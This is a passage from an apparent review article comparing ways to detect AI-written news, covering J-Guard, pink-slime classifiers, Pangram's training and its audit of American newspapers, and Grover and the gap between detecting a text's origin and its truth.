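The number rule also seems too simple. As the paper describes it, the rule requires words for every number below 10, so it would count "a 6-year-old boy" as a breach, even though AP style uses figures for ages.

### Tests on AI-written news

Kumarage and colleagues tested J-Guard on two public collections and one of their own. TuringBench pairs human-written articles, mostly from CNN and the Washington Post, with articles by older models such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and Grover. NeuralNews pairs New York Times articles with articles by Grover. For their own collection, the researchers took about 9,000 CNN and Washington Post articles and asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to write a news article for each headline. They used 70% of the articles for training, 20% for testing and 10% to decide when to stop training. They trained a separate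 version of J-Guard for each language model.

They also generated 1,000 test articles with a more demanding prompt, instructing ChatGPT to act as a journalist, report accurately and follow the AP style guide.

They compared J-Guard with a general detector that OpenAI had built from RoBERTa and trained on GPT-2 text. They tested this detector as OpenAI released it and again after fine-tuning (further training) on the same news articles as J-Guard. They also tested two simple classifiers, one using only the journalism features and the other using only Word2vec, which represents each word by its typical contexts. The table shows AUROC.

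| Detector | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 told to follow AP style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec only | 0.871 | 0.852 | 0.847 | 0.838 |
| Journalism features only | 0.931 | 0.912 | 0.883 | 0.847 |
| OpenAI detector, as released | 0.857 | 0.773 | 0.756 | 0.718 |
| OpenAI detector, fine-tuned on news | 0.980 | 0.951 | 0.925 | 0.911 |
| J-Guard | 0.975 | 0.968 | 0.934 | 0.917 |

J-Guard had the best result in most of the tests. A simple classifier using only the 14 journalism measurements also did surprisingly well, beating OpenAI's released detector on all four sets in the table. This suggests that the AI articles differed from the human ones in obvious ways.

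### How much the journalism features add

Most of J-Guard's advantage over the released OpenAI detector comes from training on news. On GPT-3.5 articles, fine-tuning the OpenAI detector on news raised its AUROC from 0.756 to 0.925, and J-Guard scored 0.009 higher. Across all seven tests with ordinary prompts, fine-tuning added an average of 0.14, and J-Guard added less than 0.01 more. On GPT-2 articles, J-Guard did slightly worse than the fine-tuned detector, which had an advantage because OpenAI had already trained it on GPT-2 text.

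This comparison may understate the value of the features, because the OpenAI detector used a larger version of RoBERTa than J-Guard did. A fairer test adds the features to a classifier and changes nothing else. Kumarage and colleagues did this with four language models, including RoBERTa, and AUROC rose for all four. But the averages with and without the features all lie between 0.90 and 0.97, so the gains cannot be large.

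The journalism features also lose much of their value when the prompt asks for AP style. On GPT-3.5 articles, they beat Word2vec by 0.036 with the ordinary prompt but by only 0.009 with the AP prompt. J-Guard still scored 0.917 with the AP prompt, but most of its accuracy probably came from RoBERTa. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, and newer models follow detailed style instructions more reliably.

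The researchers estimated how much each feature contributed to the simple classifier's verdicts. The length of the first paragraph ranked near the top for every language model, and for ChatGPT articles it contributed more than twice as much as any other feature. Breaches of AP format contributed little or nothing. J-Guard finds paragraphs by their line breaks, so a downloaded copy that had lost its line breaks would look like one very long paragraph. A detector that relies on first-paragraph length could therefore misclassify an article because of missing line breaks.

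The best evidence for the features comes from attempts to fool the detectors. When the researchers altered characters or paraphrased the text, J-Guard's AUROC fell roughly half as much as the fine-tuned OpenAI detector's, although both were trained on the same articles. This makes sense, because rewording a sentence barely changes the number of sentences in a paragraph. But sentence counts are not specific to journalism, and the researchers did not check whether general measures of layout would have helped just as much. They also did not test a paraphraser designed to imitate news conventions.

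### Problems with the assumptions about journalism

J-Guard was designed to protect news organisations from false positives, but its paper gives no false positive rate for any detector, in either the main text or the appendix, and AUROC cannot substitute for one. Later studies have measured false positive rates on news, but the J-Guard paper cannot show that its detector reduces the harm from false positives.

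One of the rules rests on Kumarage and colleagues' doubtful claim that the past tense is uncommon in news. Reporters use it constantly, as in "the council voted" or "a witness said". The error may not hurt the detector, because training determines whether past-tense sentences count towards a "human" or an "AI" verdict. In the GPT-3 test, past tense was one of the most useful features, though possibly for the opposite reason to the one the designers had in mind.

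Automated journalism is also an exception to the idea that AP style is a sign of human writing. Kumarage and colleagues note that following AP style is a central part of the Associated Press's own automated journalism. A program that fills in templates can format every date correctly, so it would be odd for a detector to treat such consistency as evidence that a person wrote the story.

Human writers often ignore AP style. The researchers assume that professional journalists wrote the human articles, and they expect J-Guard to be less accurate on other sources. A volunteer-run local site may have no style guide. British newspapers have their own, and a correct British date such as "12 December" would break J-Guard's rules. Training on such publications might solve the problem, but the version in the paper was trained on human articles from a few large American newsrooms. Its designers also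 advise against using it without a human reviewer.

### Whether news is hard to judge

Kumarage and colleagues suspect that AI text is easier to detect in news than in general writing, and offer this as a reason why their results on ChatGPT text were better than those others had reported. They also warn that news confuses detectors. Both could be true, because a detector that has rarely seen news may struggle with it until it is trained on articles, which share a form and so give it less variety to learn. Hanley and Durumeric add that news articles are usually longer than posts or comments, which gives a detector more evidence.

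A 2025 competition supports the idea that news is easy after training. Lamsiyah, Ezzini and colleagues (2025), in *M-DAIGT*, collected 7,000 CNN articles and had several language models write articles from their headlines. They measured success by F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) in one figure:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A simple classifier that used only single words and word pairs reached an F1 of about 97%. Even a language model trained on Arabic reached 96% after fine-tuning on these English articles. Since such basic methods can solve the task, it does not require special knowledge of journalism.

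But machine-written news is not unusually easy to detect. In the same competition, the same methods scored above 99% on abstracts of scientific papers. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), a test of detectors on Chinese text, reports that legal writing was the easiest of five kinds, while news and literature were generally among the harder ones. The researchers suggest that the fixed terms and structure of legal writing make machine text easier to detect, while human and machine styles can overlap more in freer kinds of writing. If so, strict conventions help detection, but news may have looser conventions than J-Guard's designers suppose. Zamaraeva and colleagues also found differences in grammar among New York Times writers, which suggests that there is no single journalistic style for a detector to learn.

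### Detecting "pink slime" local news

"Pink slime" outlets pose as local newspapers while hiding who funds them and why. They mass-produce articles, often from templates in which only the place names and figures change. In *Exposing Pink Slime Journalism* (2025), Shahriar, Ayoobi and colleagues at the University of Houston tried to distinguish these articles from genuine American local news using only the text.

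The researchers drew 40,000 articles from a public collection of pink slime. Removing near-duplicates cut the number by 76%, compared with 10% for the genuine local news. This left 9,473 pink slime articles and 10,000 genuine ones, with clear differences between them:

| | Pink slime | Genuine local news |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences per article | 8.8 | 23.0 |
| Share of simple sentences | 60% | 44% |
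| Adjectives per 1,000 words | 75 | 65 |
| Vocabulary richness | 7.26 | 10.16 |

Vocabulary richness here is the number of different words divided by the square root of the total number of words. Short texts tend to score lower on this measure, so the difference in length probably explains part of the gap.

Classifiers that used only hand-made features, such as sentence counts and vocabulary, reached an F1 of up to 80%. BERT, a language model related to RoBERTa, reached 89% after training on the full text. The researchers kept articles with similar templates together when they split the data, so the classifiers could not rely on recognising templates from training. As with J-Guard, a language model trained on the text learned most of what the hand-made features could offer, and here it also learned much that they missed.

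The BERT classifier did much worse after Shahriar and colleagues had eight language models rewrite the pink slime articles to resemble better journalism. Its F1 fell to between 61% and 69% for the six smaller models, 48% for GPT-4o-mini and 50% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The genuine articles were unchanged, so the drop came from pink slime that the classifier no longer recognised. Further training on rewritten articles raised F1 to about 75%. When this training also included some of the original pink slime, the classifier lost only about one percentage point on the original test.

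The study offers limited evidence about AI text because the original pink slime was mostly template-written. The first classifier therefore learned to separate two kinds of publisher, not people from language models. Similar features can also indicate different things. J-Guard's designers treat a short, simple opening as a mark of professional news, while short articles and simple sentences were signs of pink slime in this study. The classifier did not identify false stories either. When the researchers ran three fake-news detectors on the pink slime articles, each labelled fewer than 60% of them as fake.

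### A news-specific detector from 2026

In *From Perceptions to Evidence*, Ozdemir (2026) built a detector for Turkish news that uses no journalism features. Ozdemir collected 1,800 articles that three newspapers had published in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had ChatGPT 5.2 rewrite each one, with instructions to keep the newspaper's style, the facts, the quotations and the approximate length. This is a more realistic test than having a model write an article from only a headline, because journalists often use AI to edit or adapt existing text. The classifier also could not rely on differences in subject, because each rewrite covered the same story as its original.

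Ozdemir trained a Turkish version of BERT on 2,880 of the 3,600 articles and tested it on 360. He first converted the text to lower case and removed unnecessary punctuation and common words, which would remove much of the information that J-Guard's punctuation and format rules depend on. The classifier still did very well, with a reported F1 of 97.08%. The exact figure is uncertain because his reported precision of 99.38% and recall of 98.78% would give an F1 of 99.08%.

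The classifier then flagged about 2.5% of roughly 3,600 articles that the same newspapers had published between 2023 and 2026. Ozdemir takes this as an estimate of how much news ChatGPT had rewritten. But the classifier was wrong on about 2% of the test articles (its accuracy was 97.92%). If it wrongly flags human-written news at a similar rate, most of those flags could be false positives. The flagged share was also no higher in 2026 than in 2023, although the use of AI grew greatly. A steady error rate would produce the same pattern. Ozdemir had no independent record of how journalists wrote the articles, and acknowledges that the results may reflect a limitation of the classifier. He did not test a general detector on the same articles, so the study cannot show that a news-specific one was necessary.

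### The argument for training on news

The stronger case for a news-specific detector is for training it on news, with or without journalism features. The clearest example is the detector Hanley and Durumeric built for their survey of news sites. They compared it and several simpler versions with OpenAI's released detector on six sets of AI-written news. OpenAI's detector had an average F1 of 0.462 and caught only 4.9% of the GPT-3.5 articles. A RoBERTa classifier they trained on news averaged 0.943, and their final detector averaged 0.977. None of their versions used AP rules or any other journalism features.

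The training articles were news written by newer language models, so either the genre or the newer models could explain these gains. OpenAI had trained its detector on GPT-2 text, so the detector might have failed on GPT-3.5 articles of any kind. J-Guard's tests on GPT-2 news articles help separate the two causes. Although OpenAI's detector had already been trained on that model's output, fine-tuning it on news still raised its AUROC from 0.857 to 0.980. Training on news therefore seems to help even when the language model is familiar. Some of this gain may come from quirks of the collection, such as how its makers cleaned the text.

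It is less clear how long such training remains useful. Hanley and Durumeric's detector also worked on articles from two commercial writing services that had supplied none of its training data, with F1 scores of 0.968 and 0.990. But *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports that detectors based on linguistic features did very well on the collection they were trained on and much worse on other kinds of writing or the output of other language models. Kumarage and colleagues do not claim that J-Guard works on language models it was not trained on, and say that each new model requires its own set of news articles.

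None of these studies includes the most important comparison, which is between a detector trained on news and one trained on the same amount of mixed writing, including some news. A fair test would use text from the same language models in both training sets and compare the detectors' false positive rates, at the same recall, on newspapers that neither was trained on. J-Guard and Hanley and Durumeric's detector were compared with OpenAI's old detector, a weak baseline, and beating it does not show that news needs special treatment. Modern general detectors such as Pangram, which Russell and colleagues used for their newspaper audit, are much stronger.

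## The case that a good general detector is enough

The opposing view is that news doesn't need its own detector, because a classifier trained on enough kinds of writing will learn what human news reports look like, along with essays, reviews and emails, without being taught AP style. Pangram is the main example. Its published training method uses no journalism features, yet NewsGuard uses Pangram to find newsbots, and Russell and colleagues used it to audit American newspapers.

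### Pangram's training method

In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024), Emi and Spero, the founders of Pangram Labs, describe how they built an early version of the detector the company sells. They started with a pool of about 28 million human-written documents from 2021 or earlier, when AI text was rare. More than half were reviews, and 500,000 were news articles.

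A general detector may therefore have trained on a lot of news. Hanley and Durumeric trained their detector on about 33,000 human-written articles, a small fraction of the number in Pangram's pool. Both camps agree that training data should include news, but they disagree about whether a detector also needs features drawn from journalism, or should specialise in news at all.

For the AI side of the training data, Emi and Spero had language models write "synthetic mirrors" of human documents, which are new texts on the same topic and of about the same length. To mirror an essay, they had a model suggest a title for it and then write an essay with that title. Sometimes they also supplied the original's opening sentences, which pushed the model to continue in the same style. They removed giveaways such as "Sure, here is an essay". Because each pair matches in topic and length, the classifier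 has to rely on other differences.

Writing a mirror for every document in the pool would have cost too much, and adding more random examples soon stopped helping. Accuracy levelled off at about 40,000 examples of each kind of writing, and even 100,000 of each did not raise it above 98%. Most examples were so easy that the classifier learned nothing new from them. Emi and Spero therefore searched for hard ones, a method called hard negative mining:

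1. They trained a classifier on 360,000 documents.
2. They ran it on the pool of human-written documents and collected up to 10,000 false positives from each kind of writing.
3. They had language models write a mirror of each one.
4. They added the false positives and their mirrors to the training data and trained the classifier again.

They repeated this until the new classifier was no better than the last.

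Suppose the first classifier flags a 2018 report on a town council vote. The next classifier trains on that report, labelled "human", and on an AI-written report of the same vote, labelled "AI". Stock phrases that appear in both no longer help to tell them apart. This addresses the worry behind J-Guard that a detector will mistake house style for machine writing, and nobody has to define house style.

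The table shows false positive rates on human-written texts that Emi and Spero had kept out of training.

| | Before mining | After mining |
|---|---|---|
| News | 0.55% | 0.001% |
| Reviews | 1.81% | 0.02% |
| Scientific papers | 1.54% | 0.04% |
| Wikipedia | 5.34% | 0.05% |
| All ten kinds of writing | 2.29% | 0.02% |

News had the lowest rate of the ten kinds even before mining, which is evidence against the view that news is unusually confusing. But the 0.001% figure may rest on a single mistake. Emi and Spero held out about 4 million documents, and if news made up the same share of these as of the pool, about 70,000 were news articles, so one mistake would produce a rate of about 0.001%. The held-out articles also came from the same collections as the training articles, so they were an easier test than an unfamiliar newspaper would be.

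Email was a better test of whether broad training carries over to a new kind of writing. A version of Pangram trained without email wrongly flagged 0.8% of messages from Enron, the collapsed energy company, and missed about 2% of AI-written ones. After training on Enron messages, it made no errors on 1,000 others. Broad training therefore gave the detector most of its accuracy, and examples of email improved it further. The same is probably true of news, but a general detector can be trained on news examples as easily as a specialised one.

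For version 3, Pangram added human-written texts edited by language models to its training data. The texts were news articles, reviews, educational web pages and Reddit writing. The models edited them using 303 different instructions, such as "Make this more descriptive", and Pangram labelled each result with the amount of AI editing. Many reporters use AI in ways closer to this than to generating an article from a headline. The newspaper audit's published figures come from version 2, which predates this training.

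### The audit of American newspapers

Russell and colleagues studied how much AI text American newspapers publish. From 6,175 newspaper web addresses, they kept the 1,528 that worked and had an RSS feed, which lists a site's new articles in a form that software can read. About twice a week from 15 June to 15 September 2025, they collected up to 50 recent articles from each newspaper, 186,507 in total. They removed headers, footers and advertisements, then ran Pangram on the text. They released their results in October 2025 and published them in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on computational linguistics.

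Pangram flagged 17,059 articles, or 9.1%. It labelled 5.2% of all articles "AI-generated" and 3.9% "mixed". The share varied greatly between groups of newspapers:

| | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Print circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Print circulation below 100,000 | 9.3% |
| Boone Newsmedia (owner) | 18.3% |
| Advance Publications (owner) | 13.4% |
| Articles in English | 8.0% |
| Articles in other languages | 31.0% |

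Among the states, Maryland had the highest share (16.5%) and New Hampshire one of the lowest (2.9%).

The difference between large and small newspapers is less widespread than the table suggests. When Russell and colleagues gave every newspaper equal weight, the average share was 8.5% for the smaller papers and 5.0% for the larger ones. The medians were 2.9% and 1.8%, and a rank-based test found no significant difference. Many small newspapers publish little or no AI text, while a few publish a lot. The comparison also included just 24 large newspapers, and the circulation figures mostly date from around 2019.

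Owners differed in how much they used AI and what they used it for. At Boone, Pangram flagged 66.7% of science and technology articles and 47.1% of lifestyle articles. At Adams Publishing Group, it flagged less than 2% of articles overall but 27.4% of obituaries. Families and funeral homes often write obituaries, so that figure may be weak evidence of AI use by the company's reporters.

Across all the newspapers, weather articles had an average AI score of 27.7%, followed by science and technology at 16.1% and health at 11.7%. Crime (5.2%) and war (4.3%) scored much lower. A language model assigned these topics and matched human readers' choices 77% of the time, so small differences between topics mean little. Weather made up less than 1% of the articles, so the overall figure would barely change even if every flag on a weather report were wrong.

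Some newspapers may be using AI to rewrite other outlets' stories. When researchers looked for groups of articles with nearly the same text, Pangram labelled 3.1% of the almost exact copies "AI-generated", compared with 14.3% of the versions that were similar but not identical.

Newspapers rarely tell readers about AI use. In a sample of 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, only 7 disclosed it. In a sample of 100 newspapers, 91 had no public policy on AI. Two banned it, but Pangram's *Is AI Writing the News?* reports that both had published flagged articles. Some reporters may fail to disclose AI text because they don't know that a press release contains it.

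In the audit, the researchers could find no information about any of the staff at the Argonaut, the newsbot whose reporters are AI personas. They also found AI-written replies in Dear Annie, a popular advice column. One reporter had republished updated versions of old stories, and Pangram labelled the 2021 originals "human-written" but flagged the 2025 versions.

### Opinion pages

Russell and colleagues also collected 44,803 opinion pieces that the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal published between August 2022 and September 2025. The table compares the opinion pieces from the summer of 2025 with the same newspapers' other articles.

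| | Opinion pieces flagged | Other articles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post | 5.51% | 0.55% |
| Wall Street Journal | 4.99% | 0.74% |
| New York Times | 2.94% | 1.80% |
| All three | 4.56% | 0.71% |

Most of the flagged opinion pieces were "mixed". Guests such as politicians, executives and scientists wrote most of them, while Pangram flagged fewer than 0.5% of pieces by veteran columnists. The researchers suggest that guests lack the editorial support that a newsroom gives its staff. The contrast is also evidence that the newspapers' formal style isn't causing false positives, because if it were, Pangram should have flagged their regular columnists too.

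### Checks on the labels

The simplest way to check for false positives is to test a detector on writing from before ChatGPT. Pangram flagged 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, a false positive rate of 0.10%. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.23%. But the pieces came from three elite newspapers with many editors. They included no high school sports reports, police logs or council notices from small-town papers, where the audit found most of its AI text.

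The work of ten reporters partly fills this gap. All ten had published before ChatGPT and had at least three flagged articles in the summer of 2025. The researchers gathered about 20,000 articles by these reporters from 14 newspapers. Pangram flagged almost none of the articles from before ChatGPT, but it flagged 15.7% of those from 2023, 36.1% from 2024 and 40.4% from 2025. If Pangram were mistaking a reporter's style for AI text, it should have flagged the earlier work as well. However, a reporter's job can change, and someone who now handles more press releases might publish more AI text without generating any.

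Russell and colleagues also ran a second detector, GPTZero, on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled "AI-generated" and 500 that it had labelled "human-written". GPTZero gave the same label to 490 of the "human-written" articles but only 392 of the "AI-generated" ones, or 88.2% overall. The other 108 "AI-generated" articles could be Pangram's false positives or AI articles that GPTZero missed. GPTZero missed about 10% of AI texts in Emi and Spero's own tests, so some misses are likely. Even if GPTZero was right about all 108, the share of newspaper articles labelled "AI-generated" would fall only from 5.2% to about 4.1%.

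The agreement carries some weight because the two detectors work differently. According to Epoch AI, a research group that has tested both, GPTZero uses perplexity, while Pangram is a trained classifier that does not. But the comparison left out articles labeled "mixed", which make up more than two-fifths of the flags. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* found that this label is less reliable.

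Machine translation might have inflated the 31% rate for articles in other languages. Most of those articles were in Spanish, and newspapers may have translated them by machine, which might lead Pangram to flag an article even if a person wrote the original. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4.1 translate 300 English articles into 12 languages. Pangram had labelled 100 of the originals "human-written", 100 "mixed" and 100 "AI-generated". In Spanish, it flagged only 4 of the 100 articles it had labelled human-written in English, but missed 32 of the 200 it had flagged. Translation therefore hid AI text more often than it created false positives, and it cannot explain a rate of 31%.

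The result was less reassuring for some other languages, such as Japanese, where Pangram flagged 28 of the 100 human-labelled articles. The test also used only one translation system. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that the documentation for a later version, Pangram 4.1, lists AI translations as outside the detector's scope. Russell and colleagues treat their findings on other languages as exploratory.

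### Factual errors in flagged articles

The researchers also checked the facts in 200 articles by hand. They found at least one false or invented claim in 41 of the 100 that Pangram had labelled "AI-generated", but in only 5 of the 100 labelled "human-written". One newspaper's article about its own history said the paper prints five days a week, when it prints two. In another article, most of the quotations from a public meeting did not match the transcript.

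This gap is useful evidence that the labels track a real difference between the articles, because random labels would not produce it. It does not show that AI caused every error, since an understaffed newspaper may both rely on AI and skip fact-checking. One of the listed examples is a claim that 52% of adult women are on Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme, when the true figure is 19%. But the sentence begins "We know that", so it may accurately quote a speaker who was wrong. The comparison would also be weaker if the reviewers knew the labels, since they might have looked harder for mistakes in the AI-labelled articles.

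### How many of the flags could be wrong

Russell and colleagues cite the company's own false positive rate on news, 0.001%. Other estimates are higher. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), the documentation for a later version, reports 0.03% on 100,199 news texts in several languages. Pangram's page about the audit cites an independent University of Chicago study that found a rate of 0.08% on news. The table shows how many false positives each rate would produce if people had written all 186,507 articles.

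| False positive rate | Source | Expected false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | Pangram's held-out news articles | 2 |
| 0.03% | Pangram's multilingual news test | 56 |
| 0.08% | University of Chicago study | 149 |
| 0.10% | Opinion pieces from before December 2022 | 187 |
| 1% | Hypothetical | 1,865 |

Pangram flagged 17,059 articles, and about nine in ten of those flags would be right even if its false positive rate were 1%. The headline figure therefore doesn't depend on the company's lowest estimate of that rate. For half the flags to be wrong, the rate on these newspapers would have to be nearly 5%, about 50 times the rate on the old opinion pieces.

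The audit's smaller figures are less reliable. The 0.71% rate for news in the three national papers represents about 72 articles. At a false positive rate of 0.10%, about 10 of those flags would be wrong, and at 1% all of them could be. False positives may also be more common in certain kinds of article. Masrour and colleagues list "templated or automated writing" among the texts most prone to them, and local newspapers publish plenty of it, such as weather alerts and sports results. Running Pangram on old articles from the same small newspapers would show how much this affects the results.

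Missed AI text is probably the larger source of error. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram 3.3.2 flagged only 1 of 5,000 human-written abstracts of scientific papers. But it labelled 26.5% of AI-rewritten abstracts in the social sciences "fully human-written", rising to 45.2% in the health sciences, and the share depended strongly on which language model rewrote them. Newspapers also use AI to rewrite existing text, so if Pangram misses news rewrites at similar rates, the true share of articles containing AI text is well above 9.1%.

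Other outside tests of newer versions also found few false positives. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a period when AI text should have been rare, but caught only 70.8% of the machine-written texts in a test on languages other than English. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that Pangram 4.1 had no false positives and caught 96.7% of entirely AI-generated texts. A flag from Pangram is therefore much stronger evidence than a "human-written" label, especially for an article that AI may have rewritten.

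This evidence shows that a detector without journalism features can measure AI use across thousands of newspapers well enough to support broad conclusions. It doesn't show that a general detector is better than a news-specific one, because nobody ran J-Guard or a similar detector on the same articles. Anyone arguing for a news-specific detector now has to show that it would catch rewritten articles Pangram misses, or avoid errors on routine local reports.

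### Pangram's interest in the results

The audit was not independent of Pangram, the company whose detector it used. Business Wire's *Research Study Uncovers Extent of AI-Created Content in American News*, a press release for Pangram, lists four of the seven original authors, including Emi and Spero, as affiliated with the company. The lead author, Jenna Russell of the University of Maryland, later co-wrote the company's report on Pangram 4, a newer version of the detector.

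*Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false positive rate of 0.0041%, or about one error in 24,000 human-written documents. It also reports that the detector misses 0.34% of AI texts and has an AUROC of 0.9916. A detector with error rates that low should have an AUROC of at least 0.996 on the same test, so the figures probably come from different tests.

Pangram benefits from public concern about AI text. CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) reports that the company raised $9 million in July 2026 and has agreements with NewsGuard and the newsletter platform Substack. The Decoder reports that Pangram had 120,000 monthly users in June 2026, up from 2,700 a year earlier. A commercial interest doesn't make the results wrong, and the checks on old articles are hard to manipulate without changing the data. But the company's employees helped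 choose those checks, which didn't include a dated sample of local news.

### Individual writers

Russell and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about any particular journalist or newspaper. They describe their results as a detector's output, not as proof of who wrote an article, and say they attribute no intent or misconduct to anyone.

This caution fits the evidence, because an error rate that hardly affects a total of 17,059 can still produce a false accusation against one reporter. But the paper does not fully follow its own approach. It replaces the names of flagged opinion writers with their occupations but prints the titles of their pieces, and a title is enough to find the author. It also links to example articles, with a note that they are only illustrations.

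### Follow-ups in 2026

The researchers promised to keep the audit up to date, and in June 2026 they made a major revision to their public database (AI News Audit, *Updates*, 2026). They added articles published up to 12 June and expanded the opinion collection to 53,138 pieces. They also ran Pangram 3.3 on both collections, including the original 2025 articles, and replaced every byline with an alias. The announcement repeats the original estimate of about 9% for the summer of 2025 but gives no new overall figure. Because the detector has changed, a fair measure of growth would compare the new articles with the rescored 2025 ones, not with the 9.1% in the paper.

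In *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, the journalist Albergotti (2026) later repeated part of the opinion study by running Pangram on 310 guest columns that the same three newspapers published over about a month in the summer of 2026. Pangram labelled 10 of them "AI", meaning that it attributed at least 80% of the text to AI, and another 40 partly AI-generated. These 50 columns are 16% of the total. The audit's 4.56% covered staff columnists as well as guests and came from an older version of Pangram, so the difference between the two figures does not measure how much AI use has grown.

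Two of the writers Albergotti discusses confirmed that they had used AI, but in different ways. Stanley Druckenmiller, a billionaire investor whose Wall Street Journal column scored 100%, said he now writes everything with AI. Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College, whose Washington Post column also scored 100%, said the thinking was his own and that he had used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar.

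## The case for checking whether news is true instead of who wrote it

Pangram was right about the origin of Stanley Druckenmiller's column, as he confirmed, but its score did not measure whether the column was accurate. Some researchers think that people worried about fake news should test directly whether articles are true, because AI-text detectors only assess who or what wrote them. Early work on AI-written news largely treated detecting AI authorship and detecting false claims as one problem.

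### Grover

The best-known example is Grover, a language model that Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues built to find out what propagandists could do with one (*Defending Against Neural Fake News*, 2019). They trained it on 120 gigabytes of articles from 5,000 news sites. A user can specify a website, date, author or headline, and Grover writes the rest. From a headline linking vaccines to autism, for example, it can write an article in the style of the New York Times, then make up an author and write a more convincing headline. When Grover rewrote articles from propaganda sites, people's average rating of their trustworthiness rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3.

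Grover also served as the detector. The researchers added a marker to the end of each article and trained a final layer to classify the article as human or machine-written from the numbers Grover computed at that marker. After training on 5,000 articles of each kind, the largest version classified 92% of test articles correctly, where guessing would score 50%. The abstract gives 73% for the best rival detector, although no rival scores above 70.1% against the largest Grover in the detailed results. Grover's accuracy was above 98% when the detector was larger than the model that wrote the articles, and below 81% when it was smaller.

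Zellers and colleagues called this task "neural fake news detection", but they labelled articles only by origin, counting every human-written article as real news and every Grover article as fake. Grover generated its test articles from the headlines and other details of genuine news stories, and the researchers did not check which of its statements were false. The 92% therefore measures how well the detector recognised Grover's writing.

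Treating AI-written news as fake was easier to defend in 2019, when few honest newsrooms used language models. Zellers and colleagues acknowledged even then that template systems already wrote truthful news, and that their detector relied on patterns in the wording instead of evidence. They wanted platforms to scan news articles automatically, with human reviewers in case the software flagged real news.

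### Testing origin and truth separately

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) used Grover's detector to test origin and truth separately in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*. Earlier software had used stylometry, the analysis of writing style, to find false statements, because people often write differently when they lie. A language model, however, writes in much the same style for honest and dishonest users, so its style should reveal that a machine wrote the text but not whether the text is true.

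To test this, the researchers took CNN articles with questions about their content and had Grover answer each question in a sentence at the end of the article. One article reported that Argentina's president, Cristina Fernández, had called for dialogue with farmers over an export tax, but Grover attributed the appeal to Hilda Duhalde, one of her opponents. The researchers discarded the 29% of answers that were nonsensical and labelled the rest true or false. Finally, they deleted each article's original sentence containing the answer.

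After further training on these examples, the detector separated true answers from false ones with 71% accuracy, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common label. Some of the improvement came from length, because longer answers have more chances to include an error. A classifier that used only length reached 56%. On false answers of up to ten words, the detector's accuracy was 62%.

In another test, the researchers deleted a "not" or "no" from a New York Times article and inserted one elsewhere, where GPT-2 rated it plausible. The table compares the results with the detector's accuracy at identifying whether a human or a machine wrote the text.

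| What the detector had to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human text and articles by GPT-2 | 94% |
| Human articles with and without one added AI sentence | 95% |
| Human answers and Grover's answers | 83% |
| Grover's true answers and its false answers | 71% |
| New York Times articles before and after two changes | 53% |

The fairest comparison is between 83% and 71%, because both tests used short answers to questions about CNN articles. That gap is much smaller than the one between 95% and 53%, but it still supports the argument that style is a better guide to a text's origin than to its truth.

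The 53% result does not really come from a test of AI-written text, because people wrote almost every word of those articles. Some of the "false" articles may also have been true. The researchers examined the altered articles that human readers had missed and found that the added "not" or "no" had changed the meaning in only 60% of them.

Looking up facts seemed to help more than reading the text closely. One volunteer judged Grover's answers from the text alone and reached an F1 of 0.68, slightly below the detector's 0.71. Another volunteer, who could look up the facts, reached 0.84. Each condition had only one volunteer, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the two people.

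### Two reports that differ by one word

Suppose a language model writes two invented reports about a town's water supply. One begins:

> Tap water in Eastfield is safe to drink, Millbrook officials said.

The other is identical except for one word:

> Tap water in Eastfield is not safe to drink, Millbrook officials said.

The officials have in fact warned people not to drink the water, so the first report is false and dangerous. But the two reports look almost the same to a statistical detector. Suppose the false report has 300 tokens with an average log-probability of −2, which gives a perplexity of exp(2), or about 7.39. If the scoring model gives "not" a probability of 2% and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity of the true report is

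exp((600 + 3.91) / 301) ≈ 7.44,

where 3.91 is −log(0.02). Unless the threshold happens to fall in that tiny gap, the detector will flag both reports or neither.

A reader cannot tell from the text alone which report is true, but can find out by calling the water authority. If officials lift the warning the next day, the false report becomes true, although its text and origin have not changed.

News can combine human or AI authorship with true or false content in four ways:

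| Origin and truth | Example | What a flag tells the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Human, true | TMZ's report of Michael Jackson's death in 2009 | The flag is a false positive and may discredit a true story. |
| Human, false | A gossip story that Kim Kardashian and Kanye West had installed a panic room | The flag is a false positive, although the story does deserve suspicion. |
| AI, true | An accurate AI-written weather report from Advance Publications | The flag is right about origin but misleading if the reader takes it to mean "fake". |
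| AI, false | A report that the Three Stooges performed at the first Super Bowl | The flag is right about origin but does not identify the false claim. |

*Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) notes that TMZ, a celebrity news site, published its report nearly an hour before television networks confirmed the death. The panic-room story comes from a celebrity news collection used in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (Su, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023). A language model wrote the Three Stooges story for a test in *Many Ways to Be Fake* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2026).

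How well an AI-text detector identifies false news depends on who is using AI. Suppose a platform carries 100 false AI-written articles and 100 accurate ones. A perfect AI-text detector would flag all 200, and half of the flagged articles would be false. If honest newsrooms then increased the number of accurate AI-written articles to 900, only 10% of the flagged articles would be false, even though the detector would be just as good at identifying AI text.

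### Classifiers that mistake AI style for falsehood

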